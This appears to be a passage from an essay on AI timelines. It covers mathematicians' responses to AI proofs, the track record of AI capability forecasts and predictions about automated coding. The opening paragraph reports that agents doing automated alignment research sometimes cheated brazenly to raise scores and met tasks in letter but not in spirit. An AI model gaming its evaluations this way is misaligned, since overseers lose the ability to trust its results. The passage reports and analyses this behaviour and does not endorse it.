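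If both findings hold up, a safety researcher with short timelines should spend less time looking for fixes and more time turning vague worries into tests that an agent can work on. Such tests need care, judging by three attempts at Arcadia Impact to have agents do alignment research. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* reports that each run produced a couple of hundred proposed code changes, written up in dense jargon, and that researchers who read them often got the wrong impression. When told to raise a score, the models sometimes cheated brazenly, and it was hard to predict when they would. They also often raised the score in ways that missed the spirit of the task.

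Mistakes of this kind are more dangerous when many results share them. Suppose a developer has five studies of a new model, and each has a 20% chance of missing a fatal flaw. If the studies are independent, all five miss it in about one case in 3,000. If there is also a 5% chance that all five share a blind spot, all five miss it in about one case in 20. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that agents' results are likely to share errors because the agents have the same weights, training and data. Human researchers have common biases too, but they differ from one another more than these agents do.

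This objection applies even if no agent is scheming. It is also hard to answer by adding agents, because a hundred more copies of the same model may have the same blind spot. Developers would do better to use models from different companies, or to keep some people working on the question by other methods. Under a short timeline, this gives human experts another reason to continue research that agents could do faster.

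### Mathematicians after the autumn proofs

In October 2026 OpenAI released a batch of proofs in mathematics and theoretical computer science. One settled the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimization problems. Gasarch (2026) recalled in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* that in January, less than a year before the proof, he had expected one to take 10 to 20 years.

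Some of the reactions are adjustments to what AI can do now, and others are preparations for what it may do later. One test is whether a change would still make sense if AI stopped improving today. The new submission rules at STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, clearly would. Its committee adopted them because authors can now use AI to solve important open problems without understanding the problems, their field or why anyone cares about them. Such authors would give poor talks, and if they submitted too many papers, the committee could not discuss each one properly.

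STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years. The committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 this time, or perhaps many more without new rules. It limited each author to five papers and made submissions public under the authors' names, so that people would stand behind complete work instead of rushing out drafts. The call for papers also required a 20-to-30-minute video in which an author explains the work. Every author had to be human, and authors had to disclose any substantial use of AI. Reviewers could use AI if the authors consented.

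STOC's public list shows 1,665 papers, slightly more than the top of the expected range. Watching every video once would take about 700 hours, so the 99 committee members will presumably use them mainly when they doubt that the authors understand a paper. The limit of five papers per author does not restrict a large number of newcomers with one paper each. The machine learning conference ICLR instead allows most authors 20 papers, but only one for anyone who has never published at a major AI conference. That policy responds more directly to newcomers with AI-written papers, but it also turns away a new student's second good paper.

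Hiring committees have a similar problem, because they can now learn less about a candidate from a long list of publications. A group of theory faculty proposed that committees consider any number of a candidate's works from before July 2026, but at most three from then on, chosen by the candidate. They also want committees to test more thoroughly whether candidates understand those works, for instance by asking them to explain the mathematics at a blackboard.

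*How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) recommends these guidelines and explains why the alternatives are weak. Theory papers list authors alphabetically, so it was already hard to tell who had done what. If committees start judging candidates by their disclosures of AI use, candidates will word them to suit the committees. Recommendation letters might help, but AI now seems to write many of those too. Fortnow also blames the field for counting papers long before AI made them easy to produce.

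Under the proposal, a fourth new paper would not help a young theorist get hired, so they have more reason to spend a year on a difficult problem. But the cut-off date puts people who started recently at a disadvantage. A candidate with ten papers from before July 2026 can submit all ten plus three new ones, while a student who began research in 2025 may have little besides the three new ones.

Hiring a professor requires, in a way, a view on when AI will surpass human mathematicians, because the appointment may last thirty years. Fortnow observes that a company might wait to hire until it better understood AI's role in research and teaching, but departments fill a position when they have one because it may be gone next year. *Fall Jobs Post 2026* (2026), on Fortnow and Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, reports that quite a few departments are advertising several positions even though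 fewer students are enrolling in computer science. One possible reason is that universities need people to teach in new AI programmes. The post advises candidates to discuss AI in both their research and teaching statements.

### Leaving mathematics, or staying

Many doctoral students now get career advice that depends on expectations about future AI. In Proofs and Prompts' *The Dialectical Theorem* (2026), the mathematicians Thomas Koberda and Alex Kontorovich discuss how social media, peers and some famous professors tell students that mathematics is "solved" and they should leave while they can. Kontorovich disagrees, because he thinks people will still be paid for mathematical expertise even if AI surpasses them at essentially every technical task, so universities will have to keep training some mathematicians. His argument is more reassuring about whether the profession will survive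 than about how many people it will employ, and both matter to a student deciding whether to finish.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, described the same choice to machine learning researchers in his keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). If AI will replace everything they do within a few years, he said, perhaps they should make money as quickly as possible before their skills lose value. He believes AI will instead amplify what people can do, which makes this the best time to build skills such as judgement and taste. He takes recursive self-improvement seriously but doubts that any single laboratory milestone would suddenly put all researchers out of work.

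Someone can do both by joining an AI company, which makes such moves hard to interpret. In *End of Civilization News*, Peter Woit of Columbia attributes the hiring of prominent mathematicians and physicists to very large salaries and a share of the money from the companies' stock market listings. Those are good reasons for people to move regardless of their timeline.

Jacob Tsimerman gave a different reason. Shortly after winning the Fields Medal, he announced that he was leaving the University of Toronto to work on AI safety at OpenAI. He calls AI safety the most important question of our time, according to BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize*, and thinks a machine learning laboratory is the best place for him to work on it. The year before, he had co-written a paper about how AI could kill most or all of humanity. He is the clearest case of a leading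 mathematician changing problems because of what AI might become, and he made the change before the October proofs.

There is less evidence about how the people who stayed now choose their problems. Gasarch expects mathematicians to read the AI proofs, correct them where necessary and write versions that others can learn from. This work is needed because most of the October papers were hard even for experts to read. It may not last long enough for a student to plan a career around it, since Fortnow asked Claude for a clearer account of the Unique Games proof and got one.

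Peter Scholze, another Fields medallist, avoids the question of what AI will do next. He sees human understanding as the goal of mathematics, and he thinks about his ideas without using AI. When he endorsed the Leiden Declaration, a statement on how AI threatens the culture of mathematics, he compared thinking without it to not wanting AI to educate his children. If understanding is the goal, a problem is still worth working on after AI has solved it, but it doesn't follow that universities would pay as many people to do so.

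Some senior theoretical computer scientists worry that their colleagues are planning for too little change. Reingold (2026), in *Speeding Up the Process of Mourning*, thinks people are in a form of denial if they hope that small changes to publication rules will let everyone carry on much as before. He tells senior colleagues to "snap out of it" and lead. Canonne (2026), in *TCS, AI, and the Adults in the Room*, agrees and asks them to work out whether society pays for theory to gain knowledge, teach students or solve practical problems. The answer affects what a department should do next. If its main purpose is teaching students to think computationally, AI that proves theorems threatens it less than falling enrolment does.

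Neither of them gives a date for further advances. In *A Subversive Message of Hope*, Reingold (2026) says he can't predict how far or how fast AI will go. He objects to treating the field's future as a consequence of the next breakthrough, because that leaves out what researchers and institutions decide to do. His advice is compatible with almost any timeline, which is useful in a field whose members recently misjudged timelines by a decade or more.

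### Experiments that AI cannot speed up

Outside mathematics, most sciences depend on experiments, which take time no matter how quickly researchers come up with ideas. If AI makes only the early stages of research easier, later stages such as testing and checking limit the pace of the work. For example, a laboratory that comes up with ten hypotheses a month and tests nine adds one to its backlog each month. If AI raises those numbers to fifteen and ten, the laboratory tests more hypotheses, but its backlog grows by five a month.

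Present tools are enough to cause such a backlog, but the backlog also affects how scientists should plan for better tools. The waiting rule for computing projects supports postponing work that future AI will do quickly, such as analysing data or reading the literature. It is a poor guide to experiments whose length depends on how fast cells grow or patients recover. Future AI may analyse ten years of patient records in an hour, but collecting them will still take ten years. Someone with short timelines might therefore start the slow experiments first and leave the analysis for later.

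## How accurate forecasts of AI capability have been

Gasarch was far too cautious about the Unique Games Conjecture, and people who forecast AI more systematically have also tended to underestimate it, especially in mathematics and revenue. Their one-year forecasts of test scores have been fairly accurate. The best-known fast scenarios predicted faster progress than has occurred, though the gap is smaller than it seemed in early 2026.

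### Scoring a forecast

A common measure for yes-or-no forecasts is the Brier score, where p is the stated probability and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

score = (p − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. Giving 80% to something that happens scores 0.04, giving it 20% scores 0.64, and answering 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. Forecasters do best by stating what they really believe. If someone thinks the chance is q but states p, they should expect a score of

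q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

which is lowest when p equals q.

Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they give a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration alone isn't very useful. Someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day, in a city where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Forecasters get a better Brier score if they are well calibrated and also give higher probabilities on the days when it does rain.

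Measuring either skill takes many questions. If an event happens after a forecaster gave it a 10% chance, the forecast may have been bad, or this may have been the one time in ten. Several such misses are better evidence of bad forecasting, but only if they have separate causes, because a single unexpected advance in AI can make a dozen forecasts miss at once.

### Next year's test scores and distant dates

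Forecasts become less accurate as the event gets further away. In 2015, Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could tell what would happen from what wouldn't as reliably as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Most forecasts of AI capability look much further ahead than 300 days.

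AI systems now forecast current events about as well as the best people, and in September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament, for the first time. It is unclear how far this skill extends. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year before that win. Conditional questions ask how likely one event is if another happens. Many forecasts of full automation are conditional, for instance on nobody slowing AI development down.

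A year or two without automation is also weak evidence about which forecaster is right. Suppose a founder gives equal weight to two forecasters whose median times to automation are three and fourteen years, both with constant hazard rates. The first forecast implies a 79% chance that a year passes without automation, and the second implies 95%. After one such year, the founder should still give the first forecaster a weight of 45%, and after three such years, 37%.

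Two studies have found no sign that people who forecast the near future well deserve more trust about the distant future. One is the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* reports that the correlations between accuracy on those questions and beliefs about risks up to 2100 were all close to zero.

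The other study is a survey by the website AI Digest, in which 421 people forecast AI progress in 2025. Half expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Epoch AI compared this half with the people who expected such machines later. The second group did better on the benchmark questions by 0.07, on a scale that ran from about −6 to 2, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.39).

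One explanation is that people can agree about next year's test scores but disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Erdil, whose timelines differ largely because Erdil has less confidence than Lifland in benchmarks as a measure of progress towards full automation. Even accurate benchmark forecasts could not show which of them is right about that.

### Mathematics and hard coding problems

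The participants in the 2022 tournament badly underestimated language models. The table shows the probabilities they gave to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
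| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Better language models improved all four results together, so the table is closer to evidence of one large mistake than of four. Treating the outcomes as independent would overstate the error, because the superforecasters' probabilities would then imply about one chance in 32,000 of all four happening, and the experts' about one in 500.

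Across the 38 questions, the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But the typical participant was no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. Those rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. The participants were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the real figure was 0.01 million. Such forecasters therefore don't always underestimate technology, and it would be a mistake to shift all their dates earlier.

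LEAP, which started in June 2025 with a panel of 339 experts, has already produced a forecast about coding that was similarly too low. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hardest problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon afterwards, GPT-5.2 scored 33%, the Forecasting Research Institute reports. As a reader pointed out, the test set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had solved three between them, though no single model had solved more than one. With so few problems, GPT-5.2's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 58%. The forecast for 2026 was still too low, because it was for the best score achieved, which is already at least 33%.

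The largest surprise came in mathematics. In August and September 2025, LEAP asked experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for each of these seven problems in 2000, and people had solved only one. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. The next day the community behind Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, certified it as correct.

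The experts' first two figures almost exactly match the historical rate of one problem solved every 25 years, which gives about a 9% chance that anyone would solve another by the end of 2027 and a 19% chance by the end of 2030. In effect, the median expert expected AI to make little difference to the rate before 2030. Many of the panellists with low forecasts cited that history, while others thought AI would need an entirely new design. Those with high forecasts often cited a statement by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was close to solving one of the problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes. They were right to expect a solution soon, but it came from a different company and for a different problem.

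Some panellists may have given low forecasts because of the Clay institute's rules, not because they doubted AI. The rules require at least two years between publication and a prize, so several panellists thought the 2027 and 2030 dates were almost impossible to meet. But LEAP's question doesn't require a prize. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the Clay institute must credibly report a solution, and most of a panel of five specialists must agree that the part done with AI was original, important and probably impossible without it. The question is therefore still formally open, although the mathematics is finished.

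Forecasters on Metaculus also expected a longer wait. In about November 2025, a page created by isinlor (2020) showed a median of September 2031 for the next solution of a Millennium Prize problem by anyone, and a 25% chance of one before October 2028. If those forecasters were allowing for the two-year rule, they expected the proof itself correspondingly earlier, and November 2026 was not far outside their range. Another question, on when an AI system operating independently will solve one of these problems or show that it is undecidable (Metaculus, 2024), had a median of December 2035 from 17 forecasters. The Riemann proof may not count there, because Alpöge guided the approach and the question requires publication in a journal.

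### A disputed question about 2030

The wording of a question can matter as much as the forecasters' skill. In one survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate for human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X", with examples such as the chance of a lightning strike, the median was one in 15 million.

LEAP's first survey described three possible levels of AI at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. In the moderate scenario, it can handle almost all freelance software jobs that would take up to five days, and in the rapid scenario, no human freelancer can outperform it. Murphy and colleagues originally reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

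One of readers' two objections was that the survey offered no scenario below "slow", which they thought already required a great deal of progress. A member of the LEAP team replied that panellists were choosing the best match, so the slow scenario also covered anything slower. He added that some people thought AI had already reached that level.

The second, more damaging objection was that the survey had asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, not how likely each scenario was. An expert who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" gives the same answer as an expert who sees a 23% chance that the whole panel will. The 23% is therefore not the experts' probability of rapid progress by 2030. In December 2025 the institute changed its wording to match the question.

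### A good year for benchmark forecasts

Most of the people who took AI Digest's survey for 2025 followed AI closely. About three-quarters had some professional or academic experience in the field, usually five years or less, and AI Digest recruited most of them through X and its newsletter. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised some of the starting scores. The last column of the table compares the actual improvement with the improvement the median respondent expected, both measured from the scores after o3.

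| Benchmark | Score after o3 | Median forecast | Actual, end of 2025 | Actual gain ÷ expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software issues) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.6 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
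| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |

These are good forecasts for a fast-moving field, but some of their accuracy was luck. On FrontierMath, the median forecast was about 30% too low among people who answered before o3 and about 10% too high among those who answered afterwards. The combined forecast was almost exactly right. The starting figure of 24% also came from OpenAI's own test, while the final score came from Epoch AI, whose best result for o3 was 18.7%.

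Respondents expected scores on SWE-bench Verified to rise by 16 points, but they rose by 9. That 7-point error is large given how little room was left for improvement. Many had reasoned that companies train their models specifically for this test, and that scores rise quickly once they start to climb. Epoch AI thought those were good arguments and couldn't fully explain the miss. Flawed questions probably weren't the reason, since models had collectively solved 87% of the problems.

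When forecasting Cybench scores, many respondents did not extend the existing trend. Some also thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because they might bring unwelcome attention. The OSWorld comparison is weaker than the others because the benchmark's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025.

Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of the dangers from its models. The median probability of a higher rating was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Respondents mainly underestimated how much a model could help someone with only basic training in biology.

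Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Across the five benchmarks, revenue and a question about public opinion, about 77% of the ranges contained the answer, which is close to the 80% expected from well-calibrated forecasts. The share varied widely by question, from 87% on SWE-bench Verified to 58% on revenue. Fewer than half of those who answered each question gave a valid range, and they may have been more careful than the rest.

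### The revenue miss

The survey's largest error was on AI company revenue. The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

Part of the error came from the survey itself, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion based on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI later put the figure for the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The forecast of $16 billion implied growth by a factor of 3.4 from the survey's starting figure. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given $21.8 billion, still well short of the actual result, because the actual growth was by a factor of about 4.8. The old starting figure and the low growth estimate therefore contributed about equally to the error.

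Respondents might also have confused annualized revenue, which is one month's revenue multiplied by 12, with the total for the year. Epoch AI doubts that this explains much. Of the 33 people who explained their forecast, nine clearly meant annualized revenue and only two clearly meant the yearly total. Even most of those who misread the question would have multiplied the starting figure, which was annualized.

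Revenue is harder to forecast than a benchmark score, partly because it has no ceiling. A forecast of 88% on a test can be at most 12 points too low, but an error in a revenue growth rate compounds over time. Forecasters also had less good data on revenue to extrapolate from. In 2025, people who were unusually optimistic about AI were about right on test scores but greatly underestimated revenue, which doesn't fit well with the common view that AI improves quickly on tests and slowly in usefulness. They also overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem when about 0.6% did.

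Cotra made the same errors and still finished third in the survey. She reported in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that she had overestimated almost every benchmark except FrontierMath and had predicted revenue of about $17 billion. For the end of 2026 she forecast $110 billion for the same three companies, with a 20% chance of less than $60 billion and a 20% chance of more than $300 billion. By October, Anthropic's $81 billion and OpenAI's $50 billion together already exceeded her median. If Anthropic reaches $100 billion and OpenAI meets its own forecast of $70 billion, the total will be at least 55% above the median but well inside her range.

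### Faster software progress in 2026

After overestimating progress in software ability the year before, Cotra appears to have underestimated it for 2026. On 14 January 2026 she forecast that the longest 50% time horizon measured by METR would rise from 4 hours 49 minutes to 24 hours by the end of the year, and gave only a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. A month later Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours. Cotra then wrote in Planned Obsolescence that her forecast already seemed much too conservative, and guessed that the horizon would be above 100 hours by the end of the year.

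The estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, but the individual results were also impressive. METR estimated that 19 of its software tasks would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. Greenblatt wrote in a Redwood Research post that Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 had surprised him, and that Opus 4.6 did so again after he had raised his expectations.

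LEAP's panel was too cautious as well. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, when the longest 80% time horizon was an hour and a half, the median expert forecast 3.4 hours for the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that METR published its figure of just over three hours for Mythos on 8 May, before the survey closed. The experts expected the horizon to reach eight hours by 2030, and the superforecasters expected this by 2028. If the horizon kept doubling every four months, it would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2026.

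Cotra's 24-hour forecast may remain impossible to score properly, because METR's June estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it counted cheating. Cotra also suspects that the measure stops working for very long tasks. Unlike an hour of debugging, a project that would take one person a year can often be split into shorter jobs for several people. An AI that reliably finishes two-week tasks might therefore manage much larger projects by dividing them up, although dividing a six-month project cleanly enough could itself take two months of work.

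Her other forecasts for 2026 have done better, with one exception. She expected the Epoch Capabilities Index to be at 169 at the end of the year. The AI Futures Project put it at 161 in August, rising by 15 points a year, which would bring it to about 167 by then. She also listed five tasks that she thought AI probably still couldn't do by the end of 2026, with about 80% confidence in each. One was writing from scratch a paper that a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal could publish, and the October proofs went far beyond that. At 80% confidence, one miss in five is expected, so this miss isn't evidence of poor calibration.

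AI Digest can score its survey for 2026 once the year is over. The survey covers coding uplift, benchmarks, revenue and public opinion, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. LEAP's later waves have moved to other subjects. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers catastrophes and cybercrime, and its *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers possible benefits.

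### Two scenarios that expected AGI in 2027

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* appeared in June 2024, so several of its predictions can now be checked. By mid-2026, three of its eight main predictions were on track. Models were doing well on tests of graduate-level office work, effective compute was growing roughly tenfold a year, and investment in AI had risen even faster than he predicted. He wrongly predicted that open models would fall far behind as American companies kept their methods secret. The best Chinese open models were only about three to six months behind, though readers still disagree about how much that gap matters. The remaining four predictions, including AGI by 2027 and superintelligence in the 2030s, were for dates that had not yet arrived.

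Assessments of a forecast can change within months. In spring 2026, the highest estimate of annualized AI revenue was about $60 billion, well below the essay's forecast of $100 billion. By October, Anthropic and OpenAI had a combined $131 billion. The easiest predictions to check are the most concrete ones, so accurate predictions about chips and investment only weakly support the essay's claims about superintelligence.

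*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues published in April 2025, has AI taking over coding early in 2027 and becoming superintelligent by the end of that year. The group grades its predictions by a "pace of progress", where 1 means events are keeping up with the scenario and 0.5 means they are moving half as fast. For example, the scenario had the leading company's valuation rising from $300 billion to $500 billion in about two months. OpenAI took about six, so by a simple calculation the pace was a third.

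AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) estimated that overall progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. The estimate depended on how the group combined its results. Averaging by category gave 58–66%, while the 15 individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group preferred to average by category because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which it considers a less direct measure of progress than what AI can do.

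The individual grades varied a lot. Scores on SWE-bench Verified reached 74.5% by mid-2025, below the forecast of 85%, while OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion by the end of the year, above the forecast of $18 billion. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central forecast from the group's 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group had originally published, which contained an error. Most of the scenario's descriptions of 2025 were accurate, including its description of agents as useful for coding but unreliable as personal assistants. The race between American companies was closer than the scenario predicted, with a lead of up to two months instead of three to nine.

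The group used this pace to recalculate the scenario's dates. The scenario's final year starts in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, reaching that point would take 32 months, until December 2027. Superintelligence, which the scenario places 33 months after publication, would arrive in mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the group moved the two dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

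In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead raised their estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%. Some of the rise may come from a change in what they counted, because they dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the missed one for SWE-bench, and the computing predictions for late 2025. They also counted new failures. China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort as the scenario described, and American companies' security was worse than predicted.

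Some of the scenario's markers for the end of 2026 are now close enough to check.

| Measure | *AI 2027*'s pace, end of 2026 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Leading company's annualized revenue | $55 billion | $81 billion (Anthropic, October) |
| Leading company's valuation | $2.5 trillion | $1.8 trillion (Anthropic, 19 November) |
| Speed-up of AI research due to AI | 1.9x | 1.7x (Lifland and colleagues, November) |
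| 80% time horizon | About three working weeks | 3 hours 6 minutes (METR, May) |

Revenue is well ahead of the scenario, the research speed-up is nearly on schedule and the time horizon is far behind. Starting from May's figure and doubling every four months, the time horizon would not reach three working weeks (about 120 hours) until early 2028. It could be on pace in February and far behind by December because the scenario's curve gets steeper. Keeping up with the curve early on was therefore weak evidence that AI would keep up later.

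### Dates that moved out and back

When it was published, *AI 2027* described events that not all of its authors expected to happen in 2027. Lifland's median forecast for a milestone slightly harder than the Automated Coder was 2030. The group's forecasts moved later during 2025, and by the end of the year Lifland's median for the Automated Coder was early 2032. The forecasts then moved earlier by more than a year in the spring of 2026, slightly further in August, and again in November.

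AI Futures Project gave reasons each time. In the spring, it cited new measurements from METR, the surprising quality of Opus 4.6, and the annualized revenue of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which had passed $2.5 billion nine months after its release. It also gave some weight to researchers at AI companies who had kept their early dates when they might have been expected to push them back.

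Forecasters should revise their dates when they get new evidence, but if each revision took full account of what was known, the next would be equally likely to go either way. The group's dates moved later through 2025 and earlier through 2026. These runs suggest that the group adjusts too little at each step, although with so few revisions this could be chance. A founder who based a business plan on Lifland's median would have planned for about six years in January 2026 and about four by April.

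## Whether predictions about automated engineering work came true

Leaders of AI companies have made several predictions about when AI would automate engineering work. Most were right about the direction of change but too early. Whether each came true depends on how many companies, and how much of an engineer's job, it is taken to cover. AI now generates most new code at Google and over 90% of code contributions at Anthropic, but engineers at both companies still direct and review its work. The leaders gave no probabilities and did not define what would count as a correct prediction, so the table shows a verdict for both a narrow and a broad reading of each one.

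| Prediction | Deadline | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, March 2025: "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | September 2025 | Roughly met at Anthropic, perhaps late | Missed across the industry |
| Mark Zuckerberg, January 2025: AI as "a sort of mid-level engineer" | End of 2025 | Met, if writing code is enough | Missed for the whole job |
| Dario Amodei, January 2026: AI doing "most, maybe all" of engineers' work | January 2027 | Close, for carrying out instructions | Likely to miss |
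| Boris Cherny, early 2026: the title "software engineer" will "start to go away" | End of 2026 | Too vague to settle | Likely to miss |
| Sam Altman, October 2025: "an intern-level AI research assistant" | September 2026 | Met by OpenAI's definition | Unproven for independent work |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016: deep learning will "do better than radiologists" | 2021 | Arguable for some kinds of scan | Missed for the whole job |

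### 90% of whose code?

Amodei made the best-known of these predictions on 10 March 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). He expected AI to write 90% of the code within three to six months, and said that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it writes essentially all of it. In the same answer, he said that programmers would still have to specify what an app should do, make the main design decisions and judge whether a design was secure.

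He didn't say whose code he meant. Fortune (2025) took him to mean all code produced anywhere, and a photo caption omitted his "may", stating that AI would be writing all code a year later.

On that reading, Amodei was wrong by a wide margin. Jacobs reports in *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* that AI generated about 25% of Google's new code in October 2024, 50% by late 2025 and 75% in the spring of 2026, so Google was between 25% and 50% at Amodei's deadline in September 2025. Microsoft's chief executive put the share at 20–30% in some projects in April 2025, and Snap reported at least 65% a year later. If Google kept adding 25 points every five or six months, it would have passed 90% in about August 2026, nearly a year late. Many companies outside the technology industry are presumably further behind.

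Amodei defends the prediction by reading it more narrowly. In October 2025 he said it was "absolutely true now" within Anthropic and a number of companies it worked with, according to The Hans India's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says Claude Now Writes 90% of Code*. In February he told Patel that it had happened "at least at some places".

Anthropic's later figures raise some doubt about Amodei's claim of success. In June 2026, eight months after he first made it, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* put the share at 80%, while The Decoder put it above 90%. The company may have been counting different things at different times. But if 80% was correct by Amodei's measure, Anthropic missed his deadline by at least nine months.

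Anthropic's stock market filing of October 2026 has the firmest number, but it is hard to interpret. According to the filing, Claude wrote over 90% of code contributions in September, and the average amount of code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the filing doesn't define a contribution, which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes. The filing also doesn't show how much of Claude's code reaches users without people reworking it.

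The two figures are hard to reconcile. If both counted lines and Claude wrote exactly 90%, the average engineer would be writing 4.5 times as much code by hand as they produced in 2024. That is implausible, since some engineers at the company no longer write code at all. For people to write no more than they did in 2024, Claude's share would have to be at least about 98%. Either the true share is well above 90%, or the 90% figure counts something other than lines.

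Some employers also encourage staff to raise the share of code written with AI. Google has tied AI use to performance reviews in some cases. Jacobs reports that Meta wanted AI agents to assist with 55% of code changes in certain groups by the end of 2025, and expected 65% of engineers in some teams to write more than three-quarters of their code with AI in the first half of 2026. Engineers with such targets have a reason to use AI even for changes they could make just as quickly themselves, so the share can rise without saving anyone time.

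### Writing code and doing the job

Zuckerberg's prediction was more ambitious because it was about a person's role rather than a share of the code. On Joe Rogan's podcast in January 2025, he said that Meta and its rivals would "probably in 2025" have an AI that was effectively a mid-level engineer "that can write code" (Nolan, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg is building an AI engineer to help with coding tasks*). He expected it to be very expensive to run at first. He gave no date for the next stage, in which AI engineers, instead of people, would write much of the code in Meta's apps.

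A mid-level engineer can usually start from a loosely described problem, work on it for weeks and take responsibility for the result. By the end of 2025, AI could do many of an engineer's separate tasks, but its time horizon was only a few hours, so it could not have done the whole job. Meta's target for the last quarter of 2025 was for agents to *assist* with about half of code changes in some groups, far less than Zuckerberg had described.

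Amodei's second prediction was about the whole job of a software engineer. At Davos in January 2026 he said "we might be six to 12 months away" from a model that does most or all of what software engineers do from end to end, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. The end of that range is late January 2027. A few weeks after Davos, he told Patel that AI would manage coding from end to end within one or two years, a range that ends a year later, in early 2028.

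Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and shared the stage with him, agreed that coding was easier to automate than most work because people can check the output. He thought it was much harder for AI to come up with the right question.

Evidence from real work shows a similar division. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, people made most decisions about what to do and Claude made most decisions about how to do it. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of its production code.

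Anthropic also estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision, in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models did the rating, and they may have used too loose a standard for what counts as leading. Even if the estimate is accurate, 26% is far below the 90% that Anthropic reports for code.

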